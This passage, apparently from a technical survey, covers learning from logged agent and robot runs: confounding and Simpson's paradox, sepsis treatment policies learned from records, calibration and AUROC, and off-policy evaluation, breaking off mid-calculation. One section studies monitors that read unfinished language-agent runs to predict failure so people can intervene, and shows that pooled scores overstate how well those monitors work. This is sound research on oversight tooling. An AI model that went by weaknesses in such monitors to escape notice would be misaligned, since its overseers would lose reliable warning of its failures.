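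*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) compares RECAP with FERT, a method that has no value function. FERT imitates only successful runs and uses failures to decide which parts of them to train on most. When a run fails, FERT takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end and finds the ten most similar segments in successful runs. Training then samples the actions in and around those segments more often. The robots keep working with updated policies during training, so FERT conditions on success repeatedly. People label the outcomes and reset the scene, but don't correct the robots.

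Both methods started from the same policies, which had already been trained on demonstrations and human corrections. Each rate in the table comes from 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots used by FERT | Starting policy | RECAP | FERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| Plug in a charger and unplug a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
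| Assemble a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Pack a phone in its box | 96 | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% |

RECAP ended below its starting policy on two tasks, but both drops are within chance. FERT did better than RECAP on all five.

However, the researchers adapted RECAP for this test. They ran one round instead of several and started from a policy that had never trained with advantage labels. They also replaced the large value function, which covers many tasks, with a small network for each task. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the original system would have done.

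The amount of data differed too. For phone packing, RECAP had 458 new runs and 978 earlier ones with human corrections, while FERT had 9,834 new runs from the 96 robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also reports results for smaller fleets, with the same collection time per robot. At about 100 runs per robot, four robots would have made roughly 410 runs, close to RECAP's 458. With four robots, FERT succeeded 50.8% of the time, well below both RECAP and the starting policy. It overtook RECAP only with 16 robots, reaching 86.7%.

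Even with 16 robots, success depended on choosing which parts of the successful runs to train on. When the researchers sampled all successful runs equally, the success rate fell from the starting policy's 79.2% to 64.2%. By Bayes' rule, imitating successes should not make a policy worse at a single goal, but this assumes an exact fit to enough of the policy's own runs, which a network trained on a limited set of successes may not achieve.

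## When the log shows correlation rather than the effect of an action

Scoring actions and imitating successes both rely on which actions were correlated with success in the log. An action can be correlated with success without causing it, if the agent tended to choose it when the task was already going well. A *confounder* is anything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. When a model's inputs don't include the confounder, its estimates describe the runs in which the agent chose the action, and they can be badly wrong about what would happen if someone made the agent take it.

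### Splitting the 1,000 runs by difficulty

In the invented log of 1,000 bug-fixing runs, patching at once looked 18 percentage points better than reproducing the bug first. Suppose half the bugs were easy and half were hard, and the agent usually patched the easy ones at once.

| Bugs | Patched at once | Reproduced first |
|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 320 of 400 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| 500 hard | 20 of 100 (20%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
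| All 1,000 | 340 of 500 (68%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

Reproducing the bug first works better on both easy and hard bugs. It looks worse overall only because the agent used it mostly on hard ones. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

The pooled rates weight each action by the bugs the agent happened to use it on. To find the effect of imposing an action, we have to weight both actions by the same mix of bugs. If z is the difficulty and do(a) means that someone imposes action a, the two quantities are

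$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid a) = \sum_z \Pr(\text{success} \mid a, z)\,\Pr(z \mid a)$$

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid do(a)) = \sum_z \Pr(\text{success} \mid a, z)\,\Pr(z).$$

The second line is the *adjustment formula*. It gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% for patching and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% for reproducing. An engineer who trusted the pooled table and made the agent always patch at once would expect 680 fixes in a thousand but get 500, fewer than the 590 the agent achieved by itself.

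The confidence interval in favour of patching accounts only for chance, so it did not show that the estimate was wrong. More runs would narrow the interval around the same wrong estimate.

The formula works if, among equally difficult bugs, the agent's choice was unrelated to anything else that affects success. The log must also contain both actions at each level of difficulty, and z must be settled before the action. If reproducing a bug helps the agent find the faulty line, comparing only runs that found the line would hide that benefit.

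An outcome model can make this adjustment without being given the formula. If its input includes the bug report, and the report shows how hard the bug is, the model can learn all four success rates and will predict a higher one for reproducing the bug, whether the bug is easy or hard. The pooled table is misleading because it leaves out the report.

### The prize-or-frog game

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses a simple game to show that the same error can mislead a model about its own actions. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

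The expert wins the prize in every run in this log. A sequence model trained on it will correctly predict a prize whenever the expert opens a box. When the model chooses a box itself, it picks each one half the time, as the expert did, and then predicts a prize with certainty, but half the time it gets the frog. An outcome model trained on the same log would give both boxes a score of 1.

Let θ be the box with the prize. When the expert opens box 1, this proves that θ = 1. When the model opens box 1, it proves nothing, so θ = 1 still has probability 1/2, and the adjustment formula gives

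$$\Pr(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12.$$

The 0 comes from the rules of the game. The expert never opened the wrong box, so even a log that recorded θ would not show what happens when someone opens it.

In a longer example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitates the expert but isn't told which machine is best, and treats its own past plays as if the expert had made them. Each time it plays a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A play that pays nothing should cut those odds to a third, but the two factors together double them, so even a loss raises the probability the model gives to that machine. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds,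 the model settled on a wrong machine. When Ortega and colleagues had it learn only from the payouts, all three runs settled on the best one.

In an example from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". The people who wrote its training text often knew the facts they stated, so the model treats its own guess as evidence and repeats the error with more confidence. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes a similar problem in driving. A hazard makes the expert brake, which turns on a dashboard light, and an imitator that can't see the hazard learns to brake whenever the light is on.

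More demonstrations don't solve the problem. If an expert is available, the agent can act while the expert says what they would have done at each step, and we can train the agent on those answers. With only a log, we can't continue a run once the agent departs from it. We also can't substitute another run that starts with the agent's action, because it may come from a game with the prize in the other box.

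Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own runs removes the error, though this requires fresh trials. In the prize game, the model's choices are uninformed, so half of its runs fail and the new data give each box a score of 1/2.

### When the log is enough

Let u be everything outside the history that affects success, such as where the bug really is. Suppose the log stores everything the logging policy saw, and also records which policy, k, was acting. The policy's choice could then depend only on the history and on a random draw unrelated to u:

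$$\Pr(a \mid h, u, k) = \pi_k(a \mid h).$$

By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(u \mid h, a, k) = \Pr(u \mid h, k)\,\frac{\pi_k(a \mid h)}{\pi_k(a \mid h)} = \Pr(u \mid h, k).$$

Once we know the history and the policy, the action tells us nothing more about u. The hidden circumstances are therefore equally favourable on average whichever action the policy took, and

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid h, a, k) = \sum_u \Pr(\text{success} \mid h, a, u, k)\,\Pr(u \mid h, k) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h, do(a), k).$$

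The left side is what an outcome model learns from the log, and the right side is the effect of imposing the action and then letting policy k continue. Hidden circumstances may still determine whether a run succeeds, but they don't bias the comparison between actions. The policy must also have sometimes taken each action in that history.

Logs of language agents can come close to meeting these conditions. A language model computes its next action from the text in its context plus a random draw, so a log with the full context, the model version and the sampling settings contains everything that determined the choice apart from that draw. Logs of actions chosen by people are rarely this complete. Someone steering a robot by remote control may see parts of the room that the camera misses, or remember how the same object slipped yesterday.

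Three common practices break the conditions.

*People steer the agent.* Suppose an agent needs approval to delete files, and users refuse when they know a file matters. The deletions that go ahead will mostly be harmless, so the outcome model will learn that deleting files is safe. A written instruction from the user doesn't cause this problem if it is in the transcript, because the outcome model also receives it as input.

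*The log omits reasoning that affects later steps.* Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. If the agent discards this text after each action, the text is just part of the randomness in choosing that action and causes no bias. If the text stays in the agent's context but is missing from the log, it becomes a confounder. An agent that has worked out the cause of a bug is more likely to open the right file and also to write a good fix later, so the estimated effect of opening the file wrongly includes the effect of knowing the cause. Lyu and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their runs before training a policy, and an outcome model fitted to such runs could be biased in this way.

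*The log mixes runs from different agents without labeling them.* Suppose a strong agent fixes 80% of bugs and a weak one 40%, whether or not they write a test first. The strong agent writes a test first in 90% of its runs and the weak one in 10%. If each agent has the same number of runs, those that began with a test succeed 76% of the time and the others 44%. Writing a test has no effect here, but it indicates which agent was probably acting.

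Douglas and colleagues show that mixing skilled and random players in a log can also hide a good opening move. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win 25% of the games they open with a diamond and 50% of those they open with a heart. A skilled player who opens with a diamond always wins, but if the log has few skilled players and many random ones, most diamond openings come from random players. A policy conditioned on success will then usually open with a heart.

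### Treatment policies learned from intensive-care records

Hospital records are much further from meeting the conditions, because doctors act on things that nobody writes down. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* gives the example of a clinician's overall impression of a patient.

The best-known case is the treatment of sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Doctors use intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to derive a dosing policy from the records of 13,666 patients. The policy chose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours, and its training rewarded survival and penalized death.

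Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the policy recommended. They concluded that the policy could improve outcomes but would need clinical trials.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including some of the AI Clinician's developers, warn that both kinds of evidence can mislead. Using records of 19,275 sepsis patients, they learned their own policy and plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but they got the same U-shaped curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that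 never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients with large gaps were mainly the sickest.

They also estimated the value of each policy by reweighting recorded patients according to how well their treatment matched the policy. By one such estimate, never treating anyone was the best policy, because the estimate for it used only untreated patients, who were healthier to begin with. For the learned policy, only 25 of 3,855 test patients counted toward the estimate.

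Engineers can remove even recorded confounders when they simplify the data. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy from the clusters. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician on similar grounds, pointing out that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias couldn't explain their own policy's score, because that policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This answers that objection, but patients whose doctors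 agreed with the policy may have had better prospects for other reasons that the records don't show.

The reply also reports that simulations with the learned model gave a mortality rate of 22.47%, compared with an actual rate of 22.5% under the doctors' treatment. A confounded model would pass this test too. The pooled bug-fixing table reproduces the agent's overall success rate of 59% exactly, yet ranks the two actions in the wrong order. Komorowski and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

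Researchers can check such estimates in a simulator by running the policy. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag learned a sepsis policy from simulated records. The policy looked good when they evaluated it on the records, but it did poorly when they ran it on simulated patients.

#### A later study of vasopressin

More recent work reports how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn its results. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for when to add the drug vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine. In records of 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals, 31% received vasopressin. Under the rule, 87% would have. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule, after adjustment for recorded differences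 between patients.

The data didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that antibiotics were also missing. They report an *E-value* of 1.46 for the result. This is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both the treatment and death in order to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio R above 1,

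$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here the odds ratio is 0.81, so the risk ratio is about √0.81 = 0.90. Inverting it gives R = 1.11, and therefore E = 1.46. The end of the confidence interval closer to 1, an odds ratio of 0.91, gives an E of only 1.27.

Confounding by severity would probably make the rule look worse, because doctors tend to save the second drug for sicker patients. A hidden factor might also make it look better, for example if some teams give both vasopressin and antibiotics promptly. Murray and colleagues point out that the estimated benefit is larger than randomised trials would suggest. Those trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. But the trials didn't test this rule, and better timing could produce a larger benefit.

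A system can also perform well on average but fail in difficult cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated another system on records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations improved on doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. Most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, according to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*.

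### Choosing some actions at random

A coin flip can't depend on anything hidden, so randomising an action removes confounding even when nobody knows what the confounders are. In the bug-fixing example, an engineer could choose the first action by coin flip in 170 runs, enough for the true difference of 15 points to reach two standard errors. These runs would succeed 57.5% of the time on average instead of 59%, so about three fewer bugs would be fixed. The experiment would give the right answer, which 1,000 ordinary runs failed to do when analysed without the difficulty of each bug.

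Randomising every step is less practical. If 10% of actions in a 30-step run are random, only 4% of runs contain no random action, and the log records an agent that regularly acts at random. Randomising one step per run avoids most of this, but each run then tests an action at only one step. A language model that samples its actions already provides some randomisation at every step, though only among actions it might plausibly take.

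In medicine, randomisation is slower and more expensive. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial that randomises hospitals between two recommendations, to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute or to wait until it reaches 0.4. Both thresholds are within current practice, and doctors can depart from them for individual patients. According to BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, the trial has 2,050 participants, began in February 2024 and was due to complete its main measurements in July 2026. It takes more than two years to compare two thresholds, whereas a learned policy may make thousands of distinctions between patients.

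### Bounding the damage

When randomisation is impossible, a *sensitivity analysis* can show how strong the confounding would have to be to change a conclusion. In the pooled bug-fixing table, we don't know how often patching would have worked in the 500 runs where the agent reproduced the bug first. Suppose the odds of patching succeeding in those runs would have been within a factor Γ of the odds in the runs where the agent chose to patch, and the same for reproducing. The possible success rates if each action were imposed are then as follows.

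| Γ | Patching at once | Reproducing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 68% | 50% |
| 2 | 60–74% | 42–58% |
| 4.5 | 50–79% | 34–66% |

The ranges start to overlap at a Γ of about 2.1, so weaker confounding couldn't reverse the ranking. The actual Γ in this example is about 4.5, and at that value the ranges include the true rates of 50% and 65% but no longer show which action is better. An analyst can't work out Γ from the pooled log, so they have to judge how large it might plausibly be.

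Bounds widen quickly when there are many decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even slight confounding at every step can heavily bias an estimate. For illustration, a factor of 1.1 per step compounds to 117 over 50 steps. The paper derives more useful bounds for cases where confounding mainly affects a single decision. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) derives the tightest possible bounds for some indefinitely long problems, but approximates them because they are difficult to compute exactly.

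*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) gives bounds for confounders that take a new, independent value at each step. It finds that existing methods produce extremely conservative bounds when a confounder persists over time. A bug's difficulty lasts for the whole run, so it is a persistent confounder if the coding log doesn't reveal it.

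## Testing the predicted probabilities

An outcome model can be wrong even if its training log has no hidden confounders, so engineers compare its predictions with the outcomes of runs left out of training. They commonly use three measures, none of which directly shows whether the model can be used to choose between actions.

### Calibration, the Brier score and AUROC

A model is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% succeed. The usual measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), groups predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. A model that always predicts the overall success rate has an ECE near zero, as Hathidara (2026) notes in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, but it doesn't distinguish runs that will succeed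 from runs that will fail.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so lower is better. If the true probability is p and the model predicts c, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

The first term is due to chance, and no forecast can remove it. The second is zero only when c = p.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) points out that AUROC needs no cut-off between predicted success and predicted failure and still works when one outcome is rare. But it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every prediction would not change it. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore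 recommends applying a rule like the Brier score to the prediction at every step of a run.

AUROC also depends on how engineers combine a run's step-by-step scores into one number. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), one method gave an AUROC of 0.725 on customer-service tasks. Another method gave 0.228 from the same scores, which means failures usually ranked above successes.

### A good forecaster that cannot choose

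In the invented log of 1,000 bug-fixing runs, reproducing the bug first worked better on both easy and hard bugs. The table compares four models of that log. The second predicts 0.82 for every easy bug and 0.36 for every hard one, whatever the agent does. The third predicts the four true success rates, and the fourth subtracts 0.1 from each.

| What the model uses | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Picks the better action |
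|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 0 | 0.242 | 0.50 | No preference |
| Difficulty | 0 | 0.189 | 0.74 | No preference |
| Difficulty and action | 0 | 0.185 | 0.76 | Always |
| Difficulty and action, 0.1 too low | 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.76 | Always |

The second model is perfectly calibrated and scores almost as well as the third, but its predictions can't be used to choose between the two actions. The fourth has a worse Brier score than the second, but its predictions identify the right action every time. Bug difficulty explains most of the variation in outcomes, so a score pooled over all the bugs barely reflects how well a model distinguishes the two actions.

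### Repeated attempts at the same task

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) looks for this problem in monitors for language agents. A monitor reads an unfinished run and predicts whether it will fail, so that someone can intervene. Published AUROCs for monitors range from 0.85 to 0.94, but researchers usually calculate them by pooling runs of many different tasks, so a monitor could score highly just by recognising hard tasks.

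To separate the two abilities, the researchers used collections in which the same model attempted the same task several times.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Model–task pairs with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 22% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 28% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | 2 | 41% and 35% |

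All the benchmarks except LiveClawBench, which covers ten domains, consist of coding tasks. The *within-task AUROC* compares each success only with failures by the same model on the same task.

Two Django bugs show how pooled and within-task AUROC can differ. An agent attempted each bug ten times, fixing the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the runs and gives every attempt at the first bug a failure probability of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Its within-task AUROC is 0.50, because all attempts at the same bug have the same score.

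In general, if w is the share of pairs that come from the same model and task,

$$\text{pooled AUROC} = w \times \text{within-task AUROC} + (1-w) \times \text{AUROC on all other pairs}.$$

In the Django example, w is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. For one of the models with 500 tasks, it is 0.0007. Raising that model's within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC if nothing else changed.

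#### What predictors achieve without seeing the run

On the SWE-agent runs, a predictor that used only the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Its within-task AUROC was 0.500 by construction. This predictor serves as a comparison, since it can't be used on a new task, which has no other attempts. A predictor that used only the bug report and the repository's name reached a pooled AUROC of about 0.6. But on LiveClawBench, a predictor that used the benchmark's difficulty rating and subject label reached 0.83, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for predictors that read the run.

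Reading the current run also added little to predictions based on a record of earlier attempts. On LiveClawBench, predictions from the record alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.894 and a Brier score of 0.103. Adding the whole current run raised the AUROC to 0.923 and left the Brier score at 0.103.

#### What early monitors achieve

The researchers' own predictor for SWE-agent improved as it saw more of the run.

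| Turns seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

On SWE-rebench, which used a stronger model, the within-task figure stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first twenty turns. Other monitors did no better early on. A reconstruction of Automata, a published monitor, scored 0.51 within tasks after one turn. EarlyEval, another published monitor, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent acted, but only 0.49 to 0.52 within tasks after the first step. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activations averaged 0.51. For one of the two models tested this way, there was enough data to detect an AUROC of about 0.55, but a weaker signal may have gone undetected.

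Failures by stronger models were harder to predict. Among the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Weaker models may fail in more obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that some tests give monitors information they wouldn't have in use. Automata had an AUROC of 0.63 when tested a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 when tested at a fixed turn after seeing about as much of the run. A monitor can work out a run's final length from the number of turns in its first quarter, and final length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.61.

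### When stopping early pays

The same researchers used recorded runs to test whether a monitor would help an agent solve more coding tasks on a fixed token budget. At each step of the simulation, a policy picked a task, drew one of its recorded runs at random and deducted that run's tokens from the budget. The best practical policies favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token. Letting Automata stop runs after five turns reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, but every interval included zero.

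They then simulated monitors of different quality. Stopping runs early began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens, presumably because a smaller budget could be spent entirely on promising tasks.

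These thresholds apply to someone who has many tasks to choose from and knows the average cost of each in advance. A developer who needs a specific bug fixed can't switch to an easier one, so a weaker monitor might still be useful to them.

The share of would-be successes that a cut-off stops can depend partly on how the training data was labelled. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, trained some monitors on labels that copied each run's final outcome to all its steps. They trained others on labels that marked a failed run as failing only from its first uncorrected critical error, which a language model identified. When the monitors stopped any run with a predicted risk above 0.5, the first group stopped 87–93% of the runs that would have succeeded, and the second group stopped about 28%.

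Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to copied labels marking good early steps as failures. But if most runs fail, a correct estimate of the probability of eventual failure is above 0.5 from the start, so 0.5 is the wrong cut-off. The error-based labels mark fewer steps as failing, which lowers the scores whether or not the monitor tells runs apart any better. Comparing the two kinds of labels at the same rate of false stops would separate these explanations. With the error-based labels and a cut-off that stopped at most 20% of successful runs, the best monitors caught about 44% of failures.

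### Studies that found a signal

Three other studies report better predictions, but they measured different things.

#### Confidence near the end of a run

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five language models research difficult questions on the web and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no confidence measure averaged above 0.60, including those based on the probabilities of the model's words. These figures pool different questions, so they don't show how well confidence separates successful from failed attempts at the same question.

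The models were also overconfident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. The ECE was 0.46, the same as the gap between those two figures, so confidence must have been too high in nearly every bin.

Li and colleagues suggest that early confidence predicts little because agents often abandon their current line of search. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch. On questions of medium difficulty, one model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 just before the last switch and 0.82 five steps after it. Grouping questions by difficulty makes this better evidence than the pooled figures. A monitor couldn't use this result directly, though, because the last switch can't be identified as such during a run.

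In the main experiments, the models rated whether the next step would find useful information rather than whether the run would succeed, which may explain part of the weakness. However, asking one model about eventual success gave the same pattern on two benchmarks. Confidence was more informative on coding tasks, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through a run. This doesn't contradict the weak early results of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, because the coding figures also pool tasks of different difficulty.

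#### Confidence trained on outcomes

Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its chance of eventual success. After each run, the model received a reward of one minus the Brier score for each probability it had stated.

On ALFWorld, the household text game, training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, so always predicting 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054. The trained models scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

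The pooled AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the exact reward. The within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no detectable improvement. The models had become better at predicting which tasks they would fail, which agrees with what Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found. But only 7 to 13 tasks had both outcomes before and after training, so we could have missed a moderate improvement within tasks.

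In a second text game, TextWorld, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 (interval 0.11 to 0.43) at the first step. All attempts at a task start from the same observation, and the model states its confidence after choosing its first action. Differences in first-step confidence between attempts at the same task can therefore come only from the action, so this result is close to what is needed for choosing actions. The gain shrank to 0.07 over the first three steps and disappeared over whole runs. It also comes from a single training run.

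Hathidara also trained on recorded runs alone, which raised the pooled AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.79 to 0.86, because late steps come mostly from long runs, which tend to fail.

#### Telling runs of the same task apart

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) found much higher within-task scores. They collected 50 runs per task from each of three models, using tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed. They converted every action and response to a list of numbers, then trained simple classifiers separately for each task on about 33 labelled runs. On the remaining runs, the best classifier had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95, depending on the model and benchmark.

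These classifiers were given complete runs and labelled examples of the same task. In a customer-service task, they could learn that successful runs include a particular refund. A monitor for unfamiliar tasks wouldn't have such examples. Access to them probably explains much of the gap between these scores and the 0.66 that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found for complete coding runs, though the benchmarks also differ.

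Gill and colleagues then trained a network, Precog-RM, that needs only a few labelled runs of a new task, and tested a version of it on unfinished runs. On two benchmarks, they stopped every run for which it gave one outcome a probability of at least 90%. This stopped 45% and 37% of runs, and the predictions were right 84% and 90% of the time. On a third, medical diagnosis benchmark, it did little better than guessing. When they used Precog-RM to cut runs short during reinforcement learning, one setting saved 47% of the computation but kept only 78% of the improvement from training. So early prediction can work when labelled attempts at the same task are available, which is common during training but less so in deployment.

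### Comparing actions from the same history

The direct test of a model that chooses actions is to restart a run from a saved state and compare the results of different actions. Even a within-task AUROC is less direct, because two attempts at the same task soon have different histories, and a model may detect that one has already gone wrong without being able to identify a good next action for either. For the direct test, the engineer picks a point in a run left out of training, samples several possible actions in the same way the agent will when deployed, and scores them with the model. The engineer then restarts from that point several times with each action and checks whether the higher-scoring actions lead to success more often.

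*What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) measures actions this way in visual games, using the average points gained under a fixed continuation policy. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) copies a virtual machine's memory and disk so that each action starts from an identical state. The same method can test calibration. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) complete partial solutions to mathematics problems several times and compare a scorer's predictions with the measured success rates. They report that such scorers' predictions are often too high.

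The few results on ranking actions are modest. *Beyond Visual Quality* scored 16 candidates at each of 48 decision points. At the points where some candidates succeeded and others failed, a learned value ranked a success above a failure 54% of the time. Two other scores, one of them a vision-language model's judgement of progress, did so 40% of the time.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tested a scorer on 195 pairs of actions, using three continuations for each action. The scorer received the real result of each action before scoring it, which should make the test easier, but it ordered only 57% of the pairs correctly, about two standard errors better than guessing. It ordered 71% correctly in the quarter of pairs where its two scores were furthest apart. It also correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action always succeeded and the other always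 failed.

Even a perfect scorer wouldn't reach 100% on this test, because three continuations per action are too few to show reliably which action is better. If one action has a 60% chance of success and another has 50%, the better one succeeds more often in only 63% of such comparisons, leaving out ties. With 40 continuations per action, the number used in *Represented but Not Used* (2026) for an online store, this rises to about 84%.

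A smaller test measures only whether the scores improve the agent's choices. From each saved state, the engineer runs the agent to completion twice, once after the highest-scoring action and once after a randomly chosen candidate. If the scorer raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, about 200 states are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the agent will search through many candidates, the test should too, because search can find actions that the scorer wrongly rates highly, even when the scorer is accurate on ordinary held-out examples.

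Robots can seldom restart from an identical state, so the engineer can instead pick one decision in each run and randomly assign it either the highest-scoring action or a random candidate. Detecting the same ten-point improvement would take about 400 runs in total.

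## Estimating a new agent's success rate from old logs

Before deploying a new policy, an engineer wants to know how often it will succeed over whole runs. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from runs that a different policy produced.

Averaging the outcome model's predictions for the actions a new policy would take usually overestimates the policy's success rate if the engineer used the same model to choose the policy. The chosen policy tends to take actions whose predicted success is too high (the optimizer's curse), and the average includes those same inflated predictions. In the pooled bug-fixing table, for example, the estimated success rate for always patching at once was 68%, while the true rate was 50%. A sound estimate needs recorded outcomes that were not used to choose the policy.

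### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* averages the logged outcomes, but counts a run more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. For run i with outcome label yᵢ,

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\log}(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IW}} = \frac1n\sum_i w_i\,y_i.$$

The environment's own probabilities cancel, because both policies face the same environment.

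Suppose the new policy always reproduces the bug first and then continues like the old agent. Runs that patched at once get a weight of 0. The old agent reproduced 20% of easy bugs first, so those runs get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. It reproduced 80% of hard bugs first, which gives a weight of 1.25. These runs include 90 successes on easy bugs and 160 on hard ones, so

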